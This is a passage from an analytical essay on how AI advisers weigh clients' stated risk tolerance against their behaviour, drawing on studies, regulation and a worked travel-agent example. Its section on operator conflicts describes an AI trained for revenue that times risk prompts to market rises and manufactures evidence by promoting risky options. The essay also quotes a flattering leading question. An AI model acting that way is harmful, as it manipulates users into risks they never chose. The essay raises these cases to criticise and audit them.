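To measure how much a model's decisions depend on just a few characteristics, Ross and Lo square each characteristic's contribution and add up the squares. The result is 1 if a single characteristic determines the allocation, and close to 0 if many matter equally. For GPT-4o's stock allocations it was 0.78, nearly all of it from risk tolerance (0.882² ≈ 0.78). Income contributed very little, although it ranged from $15,000 to $920,000.

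Part of this may come from the wording. The four levels of risk tolerance were conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive and aggressive, which are also common names for portfolios, so a model could just match the labels. But Ross and Lo's main point doesn't depend on knowing the right portfolio. Financial advice has to be suitable, which means it must fit both what the client can afford to lose and what they are willing to risk, and a rule that depends almost entirely on willingness can't ensure that.

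Newer models seem to use somewhat more of the client's description. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for 1,000 fictional clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon had the most influence, and all three models chose more cautiously for older clients. Time horizon is part of risk capacity, so these models take some account of capacity, but they are more likely to overlook wealth and debts. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which posed one portfolio problem to leading models across 21 countries, found that they did not account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. An adviser needs that information for someone like the adventurous saver who plans to buy a house next year.

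Models can also confuse risk capacity with risk tolerance. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models fill in Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire while playing an investor. GPT-4o's average risk tolerance score was 29.6 when the prompt gave the investor above-average wealth and 13.2 when the wealth was below average. Wealthier people may well tolerate more risk on average, but a model can ask a client about their tolerance instead of guessing it from their wealth.

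### How human advisers compare

Human advisers appear to give a client's stated risk tolerance much less weight than AI advisers do. Bakshi and colleagues report that *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026), by Matthias Rumpf and colleagues, found one language model's advice about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as the advice of professional and lay advisers.

Human advisers are not necessarily better. Bakshi and colleagues also cite research showing that they often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, and *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* cites evidence that they recommend what they themselves believe in. A client whose caution is real and lasting may be better off with a model that responds to it.

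Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, were more favourable than Ross and Lo. They collected recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. Historically, the recommended portfolios would have performed about as well as professionally managed ones. But the profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. None of these measures how much the investor can afford to lose, so comparing them couldn't have revealed the neglect of capacity that Ross and Lo describe.

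A model can respond strongly to a client's answer and still be more cautious than a human adviser overall. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the models tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution hardly reduced long-term volatility, and it could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. Human advisers' fees cancelled much of their advantage in returns.

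Only a few studies have asked models to assign the risk profile itself. Hens and Nordlie compared two early chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, with bank experts. The chatbots' profiles didn't differ significantly from the experts' in half of the cases, and the differences had little economic importance. But the chatbots were poor at explaining the profiles they chose.

### The same client, two answers

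Relying on a client's answer is a problem partly because people often give a different one later. In the American survey that Bakshi and colleagues used to estimate the answer's reliability, the same person in each of 3,712 households answered the four-level risk question in 2007 and again in 2009. Of these people, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The average answer barely changed, so the financial crisis hadn't simply pushed everyone in one direction.

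To test how such changes affect advice, the researchers drew 800 households from the survey and wrote two descriptions of each. Both gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. They differed only in whether they included the person's 2007 or 2009 answer. For each description, seven models from five companies recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

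The recommendation moved by 10.5 percentage points on average for the steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and by 16.3 points for the least steady, Mistral Large 4. These averages include households that gave the same answer twice. Among households that changed their answer, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Sending an identical description twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the change.

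Each one-level change in the answer about risk moved the recommended share in stocks by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points on average. For one of the clients described, a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets, that would mean moving between $7,200 and $10,500 into or out of stocks. The client would have no way of knowing that choosing the neighbouring box would change the advice this much.

Some of these people may have changed their answers because their attitudes had changed, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated the audit with 171 people whose two answers were only six months apart. The recommendations moved by 11 to 18 points, about as much as before.

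The swings were largest for young clients, averaging 20.4 points for those under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often (53% against 34%), and the models' advice could also vary more for younger clients. In a separate test, the models recommended about 85% in stocks to under-40s who rated themselves 10 out of 10, but only 55% to over-60s who gave the same rating. At the other end of that scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients who rated themselves 0, regardless of age or wealth.

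### Is the swing too large?

Advice should change somewhat when a client's answer changes, because the answer contains some information about the client's attitude to risk. By Kelley's estimate, a one-level change in this answer should move the adviser's estimate of that attitude by about a third of a level. Working out how far the advice should then move also requires knowing how a model would respond to the client's true attitude, which nobody can observe.

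Bakshi and colleagues approximated this by adding a note to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly without the note as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5's response was 89% as strong without the note, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as strong. If the models had been discounting the answer for its unreliability, their responses should have been about 33% as strong without the note. By this measure, the seven models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

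The comparison assumes that each model took the note at face value. A model that ignored the note and kept discounting the answer would look worse than it is, while one that treated the note as an instruction to rely more on the answer would look better. The result also depends on the reliability of the answer, estimated at 0.47. At 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, the advice moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as it should have. At 0.8, which is higher than any retest of a single question that Bakshi and colleagues know of, advice from six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should have, but advice from Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear excess.

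The swings themselves don't depend on any of these assumptions. But Bakshi and colleagues observed recommendations, not what happened to anyone's savings, and they don't claim to know how much any household should hold in stocks. The audit also doesn't show that human advisers would be steadier.

### Warning the model about noise

A developer could try to fix the problem by telling the model that the answer is unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues tested a line saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The line reduced the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

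The warning also led several models to rely more on the client's age and to move every client towards a medium-risk portfolio, which nobody had asked them to do. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk got a recommendation of 22% in stocks on average, compared with 4% without the warning. For the client with $37,000, that is about $8,100 in stocks instead of $1,500.

Kelley's estimate would also raise some cautious clients' allocations, but by an amount that depends on each client's circumstances. It would move the average recommendation by only about 2 points, while the warning raised the average by 3.1 to 8.8 points for six of the models. A developer who wants to discount the answer would do better to calculate the corrected score in code and give it to the model. The developer can then check the size of the correction, which they can't do when it depends on a sentence in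 a prompt.

### Asking the client what changed

A warning applies to every client, so it can't separate a mistaken answer from a real change of mind. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether a question could, using 200 of the households. The model saw the client's earlier answer and today's. In two versions, today's answer was one level higher or lower. In the first, the client explained that they had misunderstood the statements and that their earlier answer still held. In the second, they said they had reconsidered and the change was deliberate. In a third version, used for comparison, the two answers were the same.

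Without the explanation, the first two versions are identical, so no adviser could treat them differently. The table shows how far the recommended share in stocks moved from the comparison version, averaged over the seven models.

| What the model had | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Both answers and the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
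| Both answers and the client's reply to a question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning roughly halved the models' response to both mistakes and deliberate changes. The question removed nearly all the unwanted movement, and the models responded slightly more to deliberate changes than before. It worked about as well when the researchers put the question and the reply into a single prompt, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation. For the 58 clients who had originally refused all risk, the question cut unwanted movement from 40.2 points to 0.8.

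As a small side effect, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients who had only confirmed an unchanged answer, so it narrowly failed a check on average advice that the researchers had set in advance.

This was close to a best case, because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies. The question gave three possible explanations for the difference (a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty), but none of the scripted clients was uncertain. Real people often will be, and some will invent a reason because they were asked for one. The experiment also doesn't show that a model would ask without being told to, or that clients' explanations are true.

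*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) tested chatbots that interviewed their clients. According to Ross and Lo, the chatbots matched human advisers at finding out clients' preferences, but could go wrong when they misread those preferences. Sawant (2026) reports in *High-Stakes Personalization* that users also preferred chatbots with an extroverted manner, even when these gave worse advice. A developer therefore can't rely on client satisfaction to show that an interview has produced the right profile.

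### Assistants that also record behaviour

Bakshi and colleagues tested models on a conflict between two self-reports, without showing them what the clients did with their money. InvestMate, an assistant Sawant built for individual investors, does use behaviour. It keeps a record of the reasons for each investment, including events that would confirm or disprove the investor's view. Every day, a language model compares that record with the news and labels the original reasoning confirmed, unchanged, weakened or broken, which adds 1, 0, −1 or −2 to a running score. An earlier version let the model set the score freely, and the scores drifted unpredictably.

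InvestMate also looks for phrases such as "my rule is" in the investor's writing, and for patterns in their trades. An investor may have a rule against buying shares whose price is collapsing, yet buy them whenever markets are volatile. Sawant argues that the assistant should store both the rule and the pattern without deciding which is the real preference. The assistant warns investors when their actions depart from their stated reasons or rules.

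This resembles the advice to record a user's plan in advance and show it to them when they depart from it. It also avoids the mistake of treating every departure as a new attitude to risk. But the evidence that it helps is a single anecdote, in which a reminder of the pattern restrained an impulsive purchase. Heimer and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt, since most participants ignored limits that weren't binding. Sawant's paper argues for a research agenda. It reports no trial with users and gives no rule for deciding when a repeated pattern should change the investor's risk profile.

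Some general-purpose assistants have rules of this kind, though not for risk. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant that stores what users say they want separately from what it infers about them. The assistant updates an inferred trait only after evidence from several sessions, and the update takes effect in the next session. A user's current request takes priority over any stored preference. These rules keep one unusual day from changing a user's profile, but behaviour across several sessions can still have a single cause, as the traveller's flights to the same Monday meeting did.

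Another design uses a statistical formula to combine evidence. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model infers how a particular user would trade off features of the available options, such as price and comfort. A program converts these inferences into starting estimates and updates them with Bayes' rule as the user makes choices. This method was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than asking the language model to predict the next choice directly from earlier choices in its prompt, and it was never significantly less accurate. For a travel agent, this suggests using the language model to interpret a user's self-report and a formula to calculate how much ten bookings should change the estimate.

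### Tests in which words and behaviour conflict

The test that comes closest to the traveller's problem is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*. Ten people answered a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk, then made 23 successive investment decisions in a simulation with ten real stocks. The researchers estimated each person's attitude to risk from these choices by assuming that they valued a stock at

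average return − λ × variance − γ × drawdown.

The drawdown is the stock's largest fall from a peak, and all three quantities cover the previous seven days. λ and γ measure how much the person dislikes volatility and large falls. When participants read a description of the attitude that their λ and γ implied, they rated its accuracy at 7.8 out of 9 on average.

Seven language models then ranked the ten stocks at each step, using a conversation based on the questionnaire and the person's earlier choices. The researchers scored each ranking on how well it fitted the person's estimated attitude to risk and on whether its top stock was the one the person bought. Llama-3.3-70B had the best score for fit, at 0.97 (a random ranking scores 0.73), but it ranked the purchased stock first only 36% of the time. XuanYuan3, a model trained on financial text, did so 54% of the time but scored 0.92 for fit.

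When given the user's earlier choices, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B produced rankings that fitted the user's estimated attitude to risk better, while XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5-72B produced rankings that fitted it worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse fit to overfitting. An AI that predicts a user's next choice well may therefore judge their attitude to risk poorly.

With only ten participants, the differences between models may not hold for other people. The test also gave the models recommendations from three simulated advisers. Two used the person's estimated λ and γ, and one of those two ranked the stocks by the full formula, so a model could score well on the first measure by copying that ranking. More importantly, both measures are based on the person's behaviour. The estimated attitude is a smoothed version of their choices, and neither measure shows whether a model gave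 the questionnaire the right weight when the choices contradicted it. Wang and colleagues also assume that λ and γ stay constant, so there is no change of attitude for a model to detect.

*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows investors over a longer period. It uses language models to simulate investors, adjusts the simulation to match patterns in the behaviour of 7,199 real users, and runs it on Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. Each investor goes through the same market with and without an adviser, to measure how the advice changes their later decisions. More accurate and personalised advice didn't always improve investors' results in proportion. The set-up assigns each investor one of three risk profiles, and the score combines investment results, business value and the quality of the advice, so an adviser gains nothing directly by noticing that a profile is wrong.

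*AlpsBench* (2026) tests whether assistants update stored information correctly. After a new conversation, an assistant has to keep, add to or modify its memories of the user, and the researchers compare the result with human judgements. The test covers preferences in general, and the new information comes from what users say rather than from a log of risky choices.

None of these tests measures whether an AI changes a user's risk profile when, and only when, it should. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still lists as an open question which preferences should prevail when stated and revealed ones conflict.

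Researchers could build such a test by extending Bakshi and colleagues' scripts. Each simulated user would have a self-report and a log of choices that contradicts it, for a reason the researchers know but the AI doesn't. The reason might be random error, a regular deadline, boldness that applies only to flights, the loss of a job or a lasting change of attitude. A good adviser would reassign only the users whose general attitude had changed. It would make a local adjustment for those who are bold only about flights, reduce the risk at once for those who had lost their jobs, and leave the others' profiles alone. The researchers should count wrong reassignments and missed ones separately, because developers will disagree about which is worse. The test could show whether an AI applies its criteria correctly, but finding out whether people are better off as a result would require a trial with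 real users.

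## Should the user be asked, told or able to refuse before being moved?

Suppose the travel agent's evidence meets every criterion for a change, so the new profile is probably right. The agent still has to decide whether and how to involve the user. It could move them without telling them (silent reassignment), notify them of the move so they can object, or propose the move and wait for them to accept. Or, before reaching any judgement, it could describe the difference between their words and their choices and ask what explains it.

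An inattentive user ends up in the new profile if the AI moves them silently or only notifies them, but stays in the old one if the AI proposes the move or asks a question they don't answer. Laibson's comparison of retirement plans suggests that this difference would affect many people.

### What asking does for accuracy

The table compares the procedures by total penalty, using the invented values from earlier: 3 for treating someone too boldly, 1 for treating them too cautiously, and 0.4 for switching profiles. Suppose the agent is considering moving 1,000 users from middle to bold. Suppose also that half of them reply to a notice or a proposal, that those who reply give the right answer 90% of the time, and that an objection to a notice stops the move before it takes effect.

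| Probability that each user is bold | No change | Silent move | Notice, half reply | Proposal, half reply | Everyone answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 850 | 850 | 646 | 646 | 442 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 550 | 502 | 702 | 454 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 430 | 444 | 724 | 459 |

At a probability of 0.95, for example, 950 of the 1,000 users are bold. A silent move gives a loss of 1,000 × 0.4 for the switching and 50 × 3 for the mistakes, or 550 in total. If everyone answers, 855 bold users accept and 95 refuse, while 5 of the other 50 users accept by mistake. The loss is then 855 × 0.4 for the bold users who accept, 95 × 1 for those who refuse and 5 × 3.4 for the users who accept by mistake, or 454 in total.

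At 0.85, the cost falls by almost half if every user answers. At 0.95, proposing a move does worse than making it silently if half the users ignore the proposal, because too many bold users stay where they were. At 0.99, moving users silently has the lowest cost. If everyone answered, the agent would receive 108 refusals, 99 of them from bold users who had answered wrongly.

Accuracy alone doesn't justify letting users refuse. One reason to let them anyway is that an agent can rarely trust a probability of 0.99, because the figure depends so much on how far the developer discounts repetitive bookings. The other is autonomy, since users have a claim to decide how an AI acting on their behalf represents them, even if they sometimes decide badly.

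Questions also take up people's time. An agent that asked about every modest mismatch would bother many users over mismatches caused only by random error, and could cause approval fatigue. It makes more sense to ask only when the answer could change what the agent does next. The best time to ask is probably while the user is already choosing a flight, because nearly everyone will then see the question, though some will answer in a hurry.

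### How a question can steer the answer

Asking a user tells the agent less if the wording pushes them to say yes. Suppose the agent estimates an 85% chance that a user is bold and proposes the bold profile. With neutral wording, 90% of bold users and 10% of the others accept, so an acceptance raises the probability to about 98%. Now suppose the agent writes, "You're clearly a confident traveller. Shall I stop wasting your time with long layovers?" If 98% of bold users and 60% of the others accept, an acceptance raises the probability only to about 90%. An agent that ignored the effect of the wording would still put it at 98% and be far too sure that the user is bold.

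A question asked before any judgement is less likely to do this, because the user has no verdict to agree with. But a neutral question, such as asking again how cautious the traveller is, will probably get the same answer as before, including any lasting error. Mentioning the bookings adds new information but may make the traveller feel accused of inconsistency.

A reasonable compromise is to state both facts without a label and ask about the next decision. The developer can check the wording by randomly assigning users to versions that list the options in different orders. If the share who pick the short connection changes a lot between versions, the answers are weak evidence of anyone's attitude to risk.

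### What European regulators expect of investment firms

Financial firms have the most developed practice, because they have to keep clients' profiles up to date. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) explain how to apply the EU's suitability rules to investment advice and portfolio management, including robo-advice. Firms must make every effort to comply. A travel agent doesn't have to follow the guidelines, but they cover most of the steps in a profile change.

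Firms should check that a client's information is reliable and consistent "without unduly relying on clients' self-assessment". They should ask for facts or examples rather than opinions. For instance, a firm should ask about a client's income and debts rather than whether they have enough money to invest. It should ask how large a loss they would accept over a given period, not whether they feel comfortable taking risks. ESMA says questionnaires should avoid self-assessment of risk tolerance, and suggests asking clients what they would choose in uncertain situations or how they would react if their portfolio lost value.

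This advice seems to conflict with the finding that simple self-ratings are much more reliable than choice tasks. A firm that replaced its general question with a few hypothetical gambles would probably get a noisier measure of its clients' attitudes.

However, the two positions are partly about different errors. Reliability measures random error, but ESMA is also worried about clients who misunderstand what they are agreeing to. If someone always says they are comfortable with risk but doesn't know that a fund can lose half its value, their answer is consistent, but advisers shouldn't act on it.

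The answer to a question about losses can also be converted directly into a portfolio, unlike a client's rating of their willingness to take risks as 6 out of 10. Suppose stocks have a volatility of 16% and earn 6% a year on average, while cash earns nothing. If returns follow a bell curve, stocks lose at least 1.645 × 16% − 6% ≈ 20% in the worst one year out of 20. A client who would accept a 10% loss in a year that bad can hold about half their money in stocks.

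But a client's stated acceptable loss is still a self-report, and it can be just as noisy. If the same client says 15% next month, the calculation puts about 74% in stocks. A careful firm could ask for the self-rating more than once and use it to compare the client with other people, and use the loss question to set a limit in money. If the two answers disagree badly, the firm should talk to the client.

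Under ESMA's guidelines, firms have a general duty to look at a client's information as a whole and contact the client to resolve any material contradiction. The guidelines give the examples of a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and one with a prudent profile and ambitious goals. They don't mention a client whose trades contradict their answers, but ESMA expects firms to know what each client holds with them, so the same duty seems to apply. Wealthfront, which isn't subject to these guidelines, uses a formula that lowers the risk score of clients whose answers conflict, which gives them no chance to explain.

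For online questionnaires, ESMA suggests alerting clients to answers that seem inconsistent and inviting them to reconsider, or flagging the answers for staff. An alert is quick, but a client can clear it by changing whichever answer is easier to change.

The guidelines also allow a firm to fill in answers about a client's knowledge and experience from past transactions, if the information is objective, relevant and reliable, and if the client can review and correct every answer. The firm shouldn't predict the client's experience from assumptions. By this standard, a travel agent could show its user "eight short connections in ten trips" as a fact to check, but it would need much more evidence to fill in "bold" as the user's risk profile.

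The firm should tell a client when new information changes their profile, whether the profile has become riskier or more conservative. It should also guard against encouraging clients to change their profile just to make a product appear suitable. One good practice is to check for profiles that change too often or changed in the days before a recommended investment, and to report them to the firm's control staff.

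Under ESMA's approach, firms therefore ask clients about contradictions and notify them of changes, but don't need them to accept the new profile. Firms should also avoid suggesting that the client decides what is suitable, or asking them to confirm that a product is suitable. This distinction is useful for other AI agents too. Users decide how much risk they are willing to take, but the operator is just as responsible for whether the result suits them, even if they accepted the proposal.

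### What is in force in late 2026

The EU came close to revising its suitability rules in 2026. A provisional agreement on a new investor protection directive would have let advisers recommend diversified, simple and cost-efficient products without assessing a client's knowledge and experience, according to *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Elvinger Hoss. But the existing rules remain in place. The European Parliament voted the agreement down in November, and the matter is now with the Council, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) by the Parliament's research service, EPRS.

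The UK regulator's *PS26/27* (FCA, 2026) set out final rules on 2 December 2026 to make it easier for firms to give advice on a narrower range of matters. Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 June 2027. Until then, the UK keeps two chapters of suitability rules, one for business under the EU-derived regime known as MiFID and one for other business. A single chapter for all investment advice will then replace them, according to *FCA concludes its advice guidance boundary review* by the law firm DWF.

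The new British approach leaves more to the adviser's judgement. In their *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, the FCA, which regulates firms, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, say firms can choose how to assess a client's attitude to risk. The method should be proportionate to the advice and the client, and firms don't need complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires. Firms should also use their judgement about how often to review whether ongoing advice is still suitable.

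The evidence on reliability partly supports this flexibility, but it doesn't support relying on a single answer. Limited advice is also risky because a firm needs to consider only the information relevant to that advice, and it may fail to recognise what is relevant. For example, a house purchase planned for next year is relevant to a question about where to invest $100,000.

American rules depend on who gives the advice. Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Brokers must consider the customer's investment profile, which includes risk tolerance, time horizon and need for cash. Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must serve the client's interests and not put their own first.

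Neither standard prescribes a particular risk question. In 2017, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers alert clients to inconsistent answers or flag those answers for review, and ESMA gives similar advice. The American rule closest to ESMA's advice on notice is a record-keeping rule. It generally requires a broker that changes the investment objectives on a customer's account to send the customer an updated record within 30 days.

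### Profiling under data protection law

Suitability rules cover only investments, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, also applies to a travel agent with European customers. The regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences or behaviour. An AI that infers a risk profile from someone's bookings is therefore profiling them.

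Under the regulation, a company can profile users without their consent if it has another legal basis, such as a contract or its own legitimate interests. It must tell people what it uses their data for and give them a copy if they ask. If it relies on legitimate interests, users can object to the profiling, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Changing a user's risk profile without telling them may therefore be lawful if the company has properly explained its profiling in general, but hiding the profiling altogether would break the law.

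People also have the right to correct inaccurate data, and European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that this covers the profile as well as the data behind it. A probability is harder to correct than a fact. In the guidelines' example, a computer system places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never falls ill, because it only gives a likelihood, but the patient may still be able to add information to it. Similarly, an estimate that the traveller has a 52% chance of being bold isn't false just because they are cautious. They should at least be able to add that eight of their bookings were for the same Monday meeting.

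Article 22 of the regulation gives stronger protection against decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. Moving someone's pension into riskier funds might count as a significant effect, though changing the order of two flights is unlikely to.

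A profile can count as a decision even if another company acts on it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. An AI company that passed its users' risk profiles to a broker might face the same argument. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so developers should check the current text.

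### How people react to what an AI infers about them

The law sets a minimum, and users may expect more. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their conversations. Their program extracted facts from each participant's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts, such as conclusions about interests, relationships and patterns of behaviour. Participants could trace each inference to the messages it came from. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of them, and the program added those it ranked most sensitive from the rest.

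Most participants were more curious than upset. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but not surprising, though there were only 12 of the latter. Monteiro and colleagues didn't test whether advance notice would have helped. Still, a user who discovers months later that their risk profile was changed without notice is likely to be surprised.

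Participants considered 77% of the inferences about them accurate, though their judgment doesn't show that the inferences were true. They considered about one in seven of the accurate ones not useful for the system to know, which suggests that accuracy alone doesn't make a profile welcome. They found another 22 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant objected that the system had treated a single request as a lasting habit, and wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong. Others had pasted in a job advertisement or brainstormed for a course, and the system had treated the material as a description of them.

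A travel agent could easily make the same mistake. Someone who books flights for a daring friend, or who takes a short connection once because of a funeral, reveals very little about their own attitude to risk. Participants wanted to be able to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have some of them expire when the task was over.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for other companies' tools that would act on the user's behalf. Some participants wanted to approve each such action, at least at first. Monteiro and colleagues point out that constant requests for permission could become an unreasonable burden, and they leave open how to balance that burden against users' wish to approve actions.

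These participants were few, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and the inferences had no consequences for them. A person may find it interesting to read that they seem bold, but feel quite differently once an agent has put their savings in riskier funds. The results are a better guide to which controls people want than to how many would accept a changed risk profile.

### When the operator gains from the move

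A company that earns more when its users take more risk has a reason to believe that those users are willing to take it. Suppose an investment firm charges 0.8% a year on stock funds and 0.2% on bond funds. A client with $100,000, 30% of it in stocks and the rest in bonds, pays $380 a year. If the firm moves the client to 90% in stocks, the fee rises to $740. A broker may also earn more from frequent trading or from lending clients money to invest. A travel company may earn more from one of two flights.

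If a company trains its AI to increase revenue, the AI may learn to raise the subject of risk after the market has gone up, when users are most likely to choose a riskier profile, even if no employee intends any harm. The AI could also create its own evidence for changing a user's profile, by promoting risky options and then citing the user's choices as a reason for the change.

Neutral questions can still produce a biased result if the operator asks them selectively. Suppose an agent asks users whose current profile suits them once a year whether they want a bolder one, but never whether they want a more cautious one. If each user has a 10% chance of accepting by mistake each time, about 41% will have moved up after five years. An auditor who reviewed each question separately would not detect the bias.

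The operator should record every question the agent asks and every change to a user's risk profile, up or down. Random error should make about as many users look too bold for their profile as too cautious, so if the agent questions those who look too bold far more often, the operator needs to explain why. Some of the same problems would be caught by ESMA's checks for frequent or conveniently timed changes, which ESMA considers especially important when a firm's interests may conflict with its client's. The staff who review the results shouldn't be paid based on sales.

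In the US, the SEC proposed a rule in 2023 that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so brokers and advisers still have their general duties but no specific rule of this kind.

Conflicts of interest can also favour caution. A bank that lends out its clients' cash may gain if they hold more of it, and a firm that fears complaints about losses may prefer conservative profiles for everyone. Requiring the user's acceptance only for moves to a higher-risk profile wouldn't protect a young saver from these firms.

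### Matching the procedure to the change

The agent can make small changes without notice, such as listing one flight above another, if the user can see and undo them and the company has explained that it learns from bookings. Before moving the user to a bolder general profile, the agent should ask about the mismatch and wait for them to accept the change, because an inattentive user could otherwise end up with risks they never agreed to. When moving the user to a more cautious profile, it should at least tell them and give them an easy way to refuse. If the user can suddenly afford to lose less, the agent should reduce the risk on new decisions at once and tell them. Selling existing investments is harder to undo, so the agent should normally ask first.

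The traveller's case needs only a local adjustment, so the agent could make it silently. A short question is still worthwhile because the traveller has said they are cautious, and missing a plane would delay them by most of a day. The message below gives them both facts and the odds without calling them bold or inconsistent. It assumes that the agent has real figures for the route and that the company earns the same from both flights. If the company earns more from one, the agent should say so in the message.

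> You told me you'd rather wait at an airport than risk missing a flight. On eight of your last ten trips, you chose a connection of about 40 minutes over one of about three hours. Did I miss a reason, such as a meeting? On this route, about 5 in 100 passengers miss the shorter connection, and they usually arrive about eight hours late. The longer connection adds 2 hours 20 minutes to the trip. We earn the same from both. Which should I list first on ordinary trips, the three-hour connection or the 40-minute one? You can also tell me how it depends on the trip, or ask me not to use your past bookings to decide. I'll always show you both. Your answer will only affect flights, and I'll ask again if missing a plane would mean missing something like a cruise. If you don't answer, I won't change anything. You can change your answer in your settings.

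The first two options should appear in random order. If the traveller picks the short connection, the agent lists it first and leaves their general profile unchanged. If they mention a Monday meeting, the agent should give less weight to the bookings that had that deadline and list the longer connection first on other trips. If they pick the three-hour connection and then book the short one again the following week, the agent shouldn't immediately resend the message, but it can keep showing both flights in the order they asked for.
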